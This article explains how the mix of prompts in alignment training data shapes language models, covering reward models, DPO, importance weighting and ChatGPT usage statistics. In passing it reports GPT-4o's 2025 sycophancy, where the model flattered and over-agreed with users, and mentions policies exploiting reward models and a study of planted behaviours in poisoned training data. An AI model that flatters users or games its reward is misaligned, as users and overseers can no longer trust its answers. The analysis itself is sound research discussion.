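# Should alignment data mirror what users ask or be reweighted toward neglected values?

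## Alignment data and its proportions

Alignment data is the collection of prompts, responses and judgements that developers use to shape how a language model behaves. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with more questions. So developers then train it on requests with good answers, and after that on judgements about which of several answers is better. Some also add documents late in pretraining for the same purpose.

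A chatbot's developer has to decide how much of each kind of material to include in the alignment data. Users send far more requests for recipes than messages about a personal crisis. The developer can collect training prompts in those proportions, so that the model is trained on what its users will ask. Or the developer can give crisis messages many times their natural share, on the grounds that a bad answer to one could lead to someone's death. The same choice applies to values. If users rarely mention animal welfare, the developer must decide whether the data should rarely mention it too.

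### From a prompt to a trained model

*OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on training software, describes the classic order of steps. First, labelers, the people a developer pays to write and judge responses, write good answers to prompts such as "Recipe for lasagna". The developer then trains the model to reproduce these demonstrations, which is called supervised fine-tuning. All later steps start from the resulting model.

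Next the model writes several responses to the lasagna prompt, and a person or another language model compares them. Labelers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the method on text, picked the best of four responses, because judging extra answers takes little extra effort once someone has read the prompt. The recorded choices are preference data. Many datasets contain pairs of responses with one marked better.

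From the choices the developer fits a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write it in this way:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the judge preferred, $y_l$ the other response, and $r$ the reward. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With no gap, each lasagna recipe has an even chance of winning; with a gap of 2, the better one wins about 88% of the time. To train the reward model, the developer looks for parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

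$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. Proportions enter the mathematics through that average. If $\mathcal{D}$ holds ninety-nine comparisons about recipes for every one about a crisis, ninety-nine of every hundred terms concern recipes.

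Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, receives a prompt and writes a response; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that high-scoring responses become likelier. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_x}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

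In this expression, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and $P_x$ is the distribution of training prompts. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when they agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Developers penalize movement because the reward model copies the judges only imperfectly, and a policy trained to maximize its scores without limit ends up with responses that score high and read badly. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a $\beta$ of 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which are harder to exploit in this way. At 0.05, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model incurs a penalty of about 0.12 in reward.

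The prompt distribution $P_x$ need not match the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. A developer can collect thousands of crisis comparisons for the reward model but rarely train the policy on crisis prompts. The reverse is also possible and arguably worse, because the policy then trains on many crisis prompts using scores that are close to guesswork, since the reward model was trained on few crisis comparisons.

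### Where developers set the proportions

Collecting prompts is the first step, and it limits every later one. Prompts can come from logs of real use, from labelers who invent them, or from red-teamers, who write prompts to draw out harmful or wrong behaviour. If nobody collects messages from people in crisis, for example, reweighting the data can't raise their share above zero.

Developers then choose how often to draw each prompt they have collected. For example, they can train a model on the same hundred crisis messages once or ten times.

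Developers can also leave the sampling unchanged and adjust how much each example counts in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. On average, tripling the weight of a crisis message has the same effect as sampling it three times as often. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, works through the simplest case, a classifier with two possible answers. If the classifier estimates whether a message comes from someone in crisis, and real crises count four times as much as other messages, it does best to report 50% when it puts the chance at 20%. The developer could flag the same messages without weights by training for accurate probabilities and lowering the threshold for action from 50% to 20%. The two methods are equivalent if what the classifier has learned is held fixed. Gans argues that they differ during training, because the weights,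 together with the usual penalties on complexity, also change which cases the classifier learns to distinguish. The proof needs a condition that can fail once any weight exceeds one. The classifier also illustrates the idea more than it models chatbot training, because a chatbot's written answer has no single threshold that developers could adjust afterwards.

Weights can also shift during training without anyone choosing to change them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Xu and colleagues show that DPO weights each comparison in proportion to $1 - p_\theta$, where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the current policy implies for the recorded choice. A lasagna pair that the policy already ranks correctly with 95% probability counts a tenth as much as a crisis pair on which it is at 50%. Common, easy prompts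 therefore count less as training goes on, whatever their share of the dataset.

Most large developers now use several rewards at once. OpenAI describes fine-tuning its models on ideal responses, then applying reinforcement learning with signals from a variety of sources, and adds that the signals' "relative weighting" shapes the models' behaviour. If one signal scores helpfulness and another scores safety, their relative weights may determine how the model answers a person in crisis, even if the data contains the share of crisis prompts that everyone wanted.

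Finally, the data depends on who judges the responses. A nurse, a student paid by the hour and a language model with a page of guidelines may rank the same two replies to a crisis message differently, and the reward model is trained on the rankings of whichever judges the developer chose. Judges also make mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 10% rise in flipped preferences, meaning labels that mark the wrong response as better, could cut alignment performance by 30%. They argue that flips depend on content, for example because long responses tire the reader. Their remedy lowers a comparison's weight as its estimated chance of being flipped nears one half, where the weight reaches zero. This is a reasonable protection against noise, but it would also remove hard moral cases if those look noisy.

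### Three distributions and two kinds of matching

Arguments about "the right mix" often confuse three things. The query distribution is how often each kind of prompt occurs when people use the deployed model, which anyone with access to the logs can count. The training mix is the share of each kind of prompt in the developer's training data. The target distribution is how much each kind of situation should count when judging the model's behaviour.

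Suppose users send ninety-nine recipe requests for every crisis message. This ratio is the query distribution. The developer trains on equal numbers of each, and that is the training mix. The developer also judges one botched reply to a person in crisis to be as bad as two hundred botched recipes, and that judgment is part of the target. The developer can't derive this weighting from usage logs, nor could they derive a weighting that counts every message equally. Equal weighting of messages is also a choice of target, and the developer could instead count every conversation or every person equally.

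The mix of training data is a means of getting the behavior a developer wants, so its proportions need not match the developer's priorities. A developer who cares no more about a crisis message than about a recipe might still train on extra crisis messages because they are harder for the model. If the model already answers crisis messages well, even a developer who cares enormously about them might add none.

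People similarly confuse two ways of following users. Prompt matching means drawing training prompts in the same proportions as users' queries, whoever judges the responses. Verdict matching means using users' own reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks, as the training signal for which responses are good. A developer can match prompts without matching verdicts by sampling prompts at random from the logs and having experienced counsellors compare the replies to any crisis messages. It can do the reverse by collecting far more crisis conversations than random sampling would supply and rewarding whichever replies the distressed users gave a thumbs-up.

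In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A fuller account, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes, describes a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and the other changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal. This evidence is limited because the update also involved memory and fresher data, each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and the company called its diagnosis early. The episode still counts against relying heavily on users' verdicts, but it gives no reason to think that the prompts were in the wrong proportions.

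### What people ask ChatGPT

The largest published study of the query distribution is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. The study randomly sampled messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans from May 2024 to mid-2025. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, the sample contained 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. A language model classified the messages, so no person read them.

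Three topics made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. Practical guidance, which covers tutoring, how-to advice, and health and fitness, took 28.3%; writing took 28.1%; and seeking information, which includes recipes, took 21.3%. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a digest from the United Nations University, gives 4.2% for computer programming, 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% for games and role-play. Users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even the 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection amounts to about 340 million messages a week.

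OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series. The October 2026 release, which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) presents in charts, runs from July 2024 to September 2026 and rests on a million consumer messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files behind it and found large shifts:

| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
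|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything work-related | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that seeking information now accounts for about one message in five, roughly the same share as writing. The share of senders aged 65 and over also tripled, from 0.9% to 2.7%, while the share aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%. A training mix that matched use in the summer of 2024 would be a poor match for current use.

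The series is not fully comparable with the earlier study. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample and restated the earlier months. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work use rose from 53% to more than 70% by mid-2025, whereas the restated series begins at 48.4% in July 2024 and stands at 67.8% in September 2026. The apparent fall from more than 70% to 67.8% may only reflect the change in method.

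Neither source covers business accounts or people under 18. The newer series also omits Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their data. Within the consumer product, the query distribution varies by plan. Rijo reports that about three quarters of requests on the free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a cheap paid plan.

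The choice of categories affects proportions more than any of these gaps. The guide that OpenAI published with the first version of the series includes the instructions for the sorting model. Cooking has its own label, with "Recipe for lasagna" as an example, but there is no label for a person in crisis. "Im feeling worried" falls under relationships and personal reflection, alongside a question about a tenth anniversary and a message from someone delighted by a promotion. The labels reflect what the user wants done, not how much harm or good depends on the response. A developer could therefore match all seven published topic shares exactly and still include no crisis messages. Drawing prompts at random from the logs avoids this problem because it keeps every kind of message in proportion, including kinds that have no label. OpenAI can do this, but outsiders have only the published tables.

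Outsiders have WildChat instead. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) offered the public free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to collect and publish their conversations without names. They gathered about a million conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns. The collection covers more languages than comparable ones and includes a wide range of toxic uses. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), fewer than half (478,498 out of 1,039,785) are in English.

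WildChat has obvious weaknesses as a sample of real use. Its volunteers found it through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and agreed to let strangers read what they typed. Someone in crisis has reason to go elsewhere. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI sampled about 100,000 of the conversations and found that about 67% had no more than two user turns and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Hardly any show a model working through a long task with tools, which is now a common way to use one. They still found the data a loose but useful guide to how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ordinary chat. The sample also reflects users' fashions and hobbies. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring chat logs, found a distinct cluster of people who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and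 more creative writing than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection.

A larger version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but the problem remains. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) could link conversations to users only through scrambled IP addresses and rough location. It removed 677,000 conversations that came from just 3,099 addresses, more than 200 each. It also found enormous spikes in daily traffic late in the period and used only the data from before September 2024. Cleaning changes the mix too. *Invisible failures* excluded every conversation tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable before sampling. That suited the study, but a developer who took prompts from a dataset filtered this way would miss many of the most awkward parts of real use.

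Debates about what alignment data lack should distinguish between "rare", "underrepresented" and "neglected". A kind of prompt is rare if it makes up a small part of the query distribution. A value is underrepresented if it has a small measured share of the alignment data. A value is neglected if it gets less weight in the model's behaviour than it ought to have, which is a moral judgement that can't be settled by counting. Crisis messages may be rare in the logs but plentiful in training and well answered, in which case the people who send them haven't been neglected. Honesty could be covered at length in a labeler's guidelines, and the model could still flatter users whenever they ask what it thinks of their novels.

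## When the mix of prompts changes the model

The mix of prompts would not affect what a model learns if the reward were correct for every response and training could give the model any behaviour on each prompt. The best way to answer a crisis message would be the same whether such messages made up half of the training prompts or one in a million. The mix matters only because real training falls short of this ideal in several ways.

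### The best response to each prompt

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive the ideal case in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. The derivation starts from the reinforcement learning objective, a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $p(x)$ for the share of prompt $x$ among the training prompts. The objective is then a sum with one term per prompt:

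$$\sum_x p(x)\,J_x(\pi), \qquad J_x(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

An unrestricted policy can change its distribution of responses to one prompt without affecting $J_x$ for any other prompt, so each $J_x$ can be maximized separately. Multiplying $J_x$ by a positive $p(x)$ doesn't change which distribution maximizes it.

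To find it, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve the first equation for $r(x,y)$, put the result into $J_x$, and the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

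The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its formula contains the starting model, the reward and $\beta$, but not $p(x)$. The only condition is that $p(x)$ must exceed zero. A prompt that never occurs has no term in the sum, so the model's answer to it doesn't affect the objective.

Suppose the starting model gives a good reply to a crisis message 10% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and the good reply earns 0.2 more reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, the formula multiplies the odds of a good reply by $e^{4}$, about 55, which raises its probability to about 86%. The number of recipe requests in the mix doesn't affect this probability.

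Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. A developer who gives every crisis reply ten extra points to mark the topic as important therefore doesn't change the best policy, though widening the gap between the scores of good and bad replies does.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, for a method that fits the policy directly to the formula for $\pi^*$ using responses from several sources. If the policy class (the set of behaviours the network can express) contains $\pi^*$, every mix that covers the relevant prompts and responses has the same optimum. Otherwise, training at best finds the closest fit, weighted by the mix, so changing the mix can change which policy fits best.

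### One setting for every prompt

The derivation assumed a separate distribution for each prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) works with such a policy, a table with separate parameters for each prompt, and proves that training on one prompt has no effect on the parameters for any other. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on a question about lasagna also slightly changes how the model answers someone in crisis. This mostly helps, because otherwise the model would learn nothing about prompts outside the training data, but it also means that updates from one kind of prompt can work against updates from another.

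A toy case makes the pull exact. Let the whole model have a single "caution" setting $t$ between 0 and 1. Common prompts, such as recipes, go best with no caution and lose $t^2$. Rare prompts, such as crisis messages, go best with full caution and lose $(1-t)^2$. If rare prompts have a share $q$ of the training mix, the average loss is

$$L(t) = (1-q)\,t^2 + q\,(1-t)^2$$

Its slope is $2(1-q)t - 2q(1-t)$, which simplifies to $2(t-q)$ and is zero at $t = q$, so the best caution setting equals the share of rare prompts.

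| Share of rare prompts in training | Best $t$ | Loss on each common prompt | Loss on each rare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under these conditions, the dispute over proportions concerns a real tradeoff. Every improvement in the model's answers to people in crisis makes its recipes worse, so the developer must decide how much recipe quality to give up. That decision depends on the stakes, which the developer would account for by applying a multiplier to the loss on the rare crisis prompts.

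If the model can instead distinguish the two kinds of message and use a separate setting for each, the loss becomes $(1-q)\,t_{\text{common}}^2 + q\,(1-t_{\text{rare}})^2$. The best settings are then $t_{\text{common}} = 0$ and $t_{\text{rare}} = 1$ for any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, so a mix with 1% crisis messages leads to the same model as a mix with 50%.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the model recognises nine crisis messages in ten, while the tenth looks exactly like an ordinary request. The recognised messages get full caution under any mix. The unrecognised ones get the same level of caution as ordinary requests, and the best level equals the crisis share of that combined group, which is about 0.1% when crisis messages make up 1% of training and about 9% when they make up half. Even a fifty-fold increase in the crisis share of training therefore does little for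 people whose messages the model fails to recognise, and better recognition would help them far more.

However, a model learns to recognize the kind of message through training. Gans describes an extreme case in which a weighted classifier learns to give the two kinds of message almost the same score, and no later choice of threshold can separate them again.

A developer can test whether crisis prompts and ordinary prompts share a setting in the model by training several copies, each with a different proportion of crisis prompts, until their behavior stabilizes, and then asking each copy for a lasagna recipe. If the recipes gain warnings and helpline numbers as the proportion of crisis prompts rises, the two kinds of prompt share a setting that should be separate.

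### Too little capacity

Two behaviours can share weights without conflict if the network has enough capacity for both. Statisticians see the same thing in curve fitting. With enough data, a model that can represent the true curve will fit it wherever the training points lie. A straight line can't represent a bend, so it fits best where there are the most points, and the line changes when the points are distributed differently.

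In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) extend this classic result to kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that includes very flexible ones. They prove that if the true function lies outside the model class, even a flexible method converges to an approximation that depends on the training distribution. They add that enlarging a model tends to make it more robust to the choice of distribution, because it comes closer to containing the true function.

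In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how abruptly limited capacity can affect what a language model learns. They pretrained small models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies, each with five facts such as a birth city and an employer. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% of the mix or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy up to a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

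With biographies at a 20% share, the smaller model's accuracy remained near zero even after it had seen each one about 3,000 times. The researchers' explanation is that a network with limited capacity does best by storing whatever lowers its average loss most per unit of capacity, and below a critical share, biographies lower it less than more web text does. This critical share falls as models grow.

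These runs pretrained models on millions of unrelated facts, which is a very demanding test of storage. Care towards a distressed person is a general pattern that presumably needs far less capacity, and deployed models are much larger than the ones in the main experiments. Limited capacity is therefore less likely to be an obstacle for crisis messages than for the many rare moral or cultural situations that each need their own knowledge. If capacity is the obstacle, the weakness should persist with longer training on the same mix but disappear in a larger model.

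### Too little training

Even with separate settings and ample room, training has to stop at some point. Return to the toy case with two settings, start both at 0, and let each training step move a setting by a tenth of its slope. The common setting is already right. The rare one climbs according to

$$t_{\text{rare}} = 1 - (1 - 0.2\,q)^{s}$$

after $s$ steps. With crisis messages at 50% of the mix, it is practically at 1 after a hundred steps. At 1% it has reached only 0.18, and after a thousand steps 0.86. The mix determines how quickly the model arrives, although the destination is the same. Oversampling in this situation costs the recipes nothing, because they were fine from the start. A developer can recognise the situation by training for longer, since the gap between mixes should then close.

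Gogolashvili and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Byrd and Lipton trained neural networks to classify images, with heavier weights on some classes. The weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded once the network had separated the classes.

Reinforcement learning has a further limit, because the policy can only earn reward for responses it writes during training. In principle, $\pi^*$ raises the probability of any good response the starting model could produce, but in practice the developer has to sample the prompt often enough for that response to appear. Suppose a model writes a good crisis reply once in 200 attempts, and the developer samples eight replies each time the prompt comes up. If the prompt comes up ten times, the chance of getting at least one good reply is about one in three.

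*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the bottleneck by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, started with a 0.48% chance of producing it and reached 10%. When the researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to raise the starting chance to 14%, the same model reached 98.7%. Without that fine-tuning, partial credit for near misses took the model to 48.8%. This suggests that, for rare prompts, a few good demonstrations or a reward for partial improvement may help more than increasing their share of the mix.

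The training algorithm can also change the mix on its own. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *CurveRL* that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in effect weights each prompt by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_\theta(x)\,\big(1-p_\theta(x)\big)}}$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the chance that the current policy's response passes a pass-or-fail check. A prompt with a 1% pass rate counts about five times as much as one with a 50% pass rate. The formula holds for an unlimited number of sampled responses, though. With only eight, a prompt at 1% yields eight failures 92% of the time, and GRPO, which compares responses with one another, then has nothing to learn from. So the hardest prompts can count for much more or much less than their nominal share, depending on a sampling budget that few people would think of as a decision about values.

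### Too few comparisons behind the reward

The ideal case also assumed a correct reward. If the reward model has seen few crisis comparisons, even an unrestricted policy with unlimited training converges to the $\pi^*$ of a mistaken reward. The formula divides the reward by $\beta$ before taking the exponential, which magnifies small errors. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used, an error of 0.1 in the reward gap between two replies changes the odds between them by a factor of about 7, and an error of 0.5 changes them by a factor of about 22,000.

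The mix of comparisons matters here, not the mix of prompts used in reinforcement learning. Drawing more crisis prompts during reinforcement learning only brings the policy to the wrong answer sooner. Showing the same hundred crisis comparisons ten times is also no substitute for having a thousand different ones. Cheng and colleagues separate the error caused by incomplete optimisation, which more passes over the same records can reduce, from the error caused by having few records, which only new data can reduce.

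This fault is easy to miss because the reported training score rises whether or not the replies improve. A developer should check the reward model's accuracy on crisis comparisons separately from its overall accuracy, using comparisons that were not used to train it and were judged by people who know the subject. If 99 in 100 comparisons concern recipes, the overall accuracy would look excellent even if the model did no better than chance on the crisis comparisons.

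### Experiments with broad and narrow prompt sets

Few published experiments change the prompts and hold everything else constant. Clay and colleagues come close, though in an unusual setting. They trained models by reinforcement learning with rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, regardless of the response. They suspected that the choice of prompts explained an earlier finding that such rewards could improve mathematics scores in Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, but not in other families.

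For both OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the broad set had 10,000 prompts and the narrow set had 100 mathematics prompts. OLMo 3's broad set was split evenly among mathematics, coding and instruction following, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's came from WildChat, the public collection of real conversations.

On the broad set, the fine-tuned OLMo model collapsed at around step 400, with sharp drops in school mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. On the narrow set, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge slipped only from about 65% to 62% and instruction following from 79% to 77%. Qwen's mathematics improved on the narrow set, whereas on the broad set its score barely changed on one mathematics benchmark and fell on the other. The researchers' explanation is that random rewards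 on a few repeated prompts reinforce whatever the model already tends to answer, and Qwen's usual answers to these problems were good.

The experiment has two serious limits as evidence about proportions. First, the broad sets had a hundred times as many prompts as the narrow ones, so breadth and repetition varied together, and the researchers attribute the narrowing to repetition. Second, the reward was pure noise, which no developer trains on, so the results can't establish which mix works best when the reward is meaningful.

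These findings do matter for a developer whose reward model is close to guessing on crisis messages. If the OLMo pattern carries over, training concentrated on those prompts with a bad reward would damage the crisis replies and leave nearly everything else intact, and standard benchmarks would not detect the damage.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) tested the choice of prompts while keeping their number fixed. The researchers ranked the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by how much the preference between two responses varies from pair to pair. They then trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on half of the prompts at a time. On a standard test that corrects for answer length, the win rate was 36.2% for the half with the most variation, 34.9% for a random half, and 34.8% for the half with the least variation. The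 largest difference, 1.4 points, is small, but the test averages over ordinary requests and could hide a large change on a rare kind of prompt.

### Share or number of examples

Developers describe a mix in percentages. In the toy case, whether those percentages matter depends on whether the model has one shared setting or separate ones. With one shared setting, the result depends only on the share of rare prompts, so doubling all the data changes nothing. With separate settings and limited training, the result depends almost entirely on $q \times s$, the number of rare examples the model has seen, so adding recipes while keeping those examples does no harm.

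Experiments differ on whether the number of examples or their share of the data determines what a model learns. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters picked up a planted behaviour from about the same number of documents, even though those documents made up a share of the data some twenty times smaller for the largest model. In the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues, thousands of repetitions had no effect until the biographies made up a large enough share of the data. A large body of facts competes with the web text for the model's capacity, whereas a single distinctive behaviour needs little capacity and conflicts with nothing else.

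In the most direct test for fine-tuning, *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems, programming tasks and ShareGPT, a set of general conversations. They kept all the mathematics and programming data and varied the amount of ShareGPT data from 1/256 of the set to all of it. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but programming scores fluctuated noticeably, which the researchers attribute to code in ShareGPT that is written in a different style. They also found that general conversational ability appeared after about a thousand examples and improved slowly after that. They concluded that the amount of each kind of data matters more than the ratio between them, except where the kinds resemble each other.

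That exception fits the toy case well, in which proportions matter when the model can't keep two kinds of prompt apart. A developer can test for this fairly easily by leaving the crisis examples unchanged, doubling the number of recipes, and training long enough to pass through the crisis examples as many times as before. If the crisis replies get worse, the share matters, and the developer faces a trade-off. If they don't, more and better crisis examples should help without cutting the recipes.

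The mix of prompts may matter more for some crisis messages than for others. An explicit statement of suicidal intent is unlike anything else in the logs, and a model could learn to handle it from a modest number of good examples under almost any mix. But "I can't do this any more", from someone who has spent the past hour asking for help with an essay, looks much like an ordinary complaint about homework. The mix is most likely to change how the model responds to ambiguous messages like this one.

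## Importance weighting between the data collected and the target

A developer can train or test for a different mix of prompts from the one collected by counting some examples more than others. Suppose crisis messages make up 10% of the training prompts but 0.05% of real use. Counting each crisis message for much less, and everything else for slightly more, turns an average over the training prompts into an estimate of the average over real use. The same method can reweight logs with few crisis messages toward a target that gives them a large share, but the resulting estimate is much less precise because it depends heavily on those few messages.

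### The weight on each prompt

The importance weight of a prompt $x$ is its share of the target distribution divided by its share of the training mix:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

If the target is real use, each crisis message gets a weight of 0.0005/0.1, or 0.005, and every other message gets 0.9995/0.9, about 1.11. Write $\ell(x)$ for the model's loss on a prompt. The weighted average over the training mix is then

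$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(x)\big] &= \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x)\\ &= \sum_x p_{\text{target}}(x)\,\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\ell(x)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The training shares cancel, so the weighted average is unbiased. Over many samples, it comes out at the target's average loss, whatever mix the developer collected.

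*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied this idea to fitting models. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines covariate shift as a setting in which inputs occur with different frequencies in training and in use, but the relation between each input and its correct output stays the same. For preference data, this means that the better of two replies in the training set would also be the better one in use. Weighting prompts can therefore make up for a shortage of crisis messages, but not for a hurried labeler who preferred replies that an experienced counsellor would have rejected.

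Shimodaira also showed that if the model can't represent the true relation, the ratio above is the best weight in large samples. If the model can represent it, equal weights are best, because there is no systematic error to correct and unequal weights add noise. With moderate amounts of data, the best choice lies between the two.

The cancellation fails for any kind of prompt missing from the collected data, because its training share is zero. If crisis messages are missing and make up 0.05% of the target, the weighted average covers the other 99.95% and shows no sign of a problem. If the target gives them a third of the weight, the average leaves out a third of what the developer cares about.

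For kinds of prompt missing from the data, the developer has to hope that the model generalises, and how well it does depends partly on the training method. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared DPO with an explicit reward model, using Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. One test trained both on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then evaluated them on summaries of news articles judged by the same labelers. DPO did consistently worse than the explicit reward model under this shift. Reddit posts and news articles differ much less than recipe requests and messages from a suicidal user, so the result may understate the problem.

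Even when the data includes neglected prompts, a developer has to identify them before giving them more weight. Suppose 10,000 logged messages include five from people in crisis, and a classifier finds all five but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. That adds about 50 ordinary messages, which receive about 91% of any extra weight. Kimura and Hino report that methods for estimating the ratio between the target and data distributions become much less accurate when the two are far apart, which is when a developer most needs the weights.

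### How much data remains after weighting

An unbiased average can still be a very noisy one. If a few examples carry most of the weight, the result depends heavily on which examples they happened to be. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The formula follows from assuming that the examples are independent, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$, and a plain average of $n$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives $n_{\text{eff}}$. With equal weights, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the actual number of examples.

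Now take 10,000 examples in each direction:

| | Many crisis messages, weighted down | Few crisis messages, weighted up |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages collected | 1,000 (10%) | 5 (0.05%) |
| Share in the target | 0.05% | 10% |
| Weight on each crisis message | 0.005 | 200 |
| Weight on every other message | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| Sum of the weights | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sum of the squared weights | 11,100 | 208,104 |
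| Effective examples | about 9,009 | about 480 |

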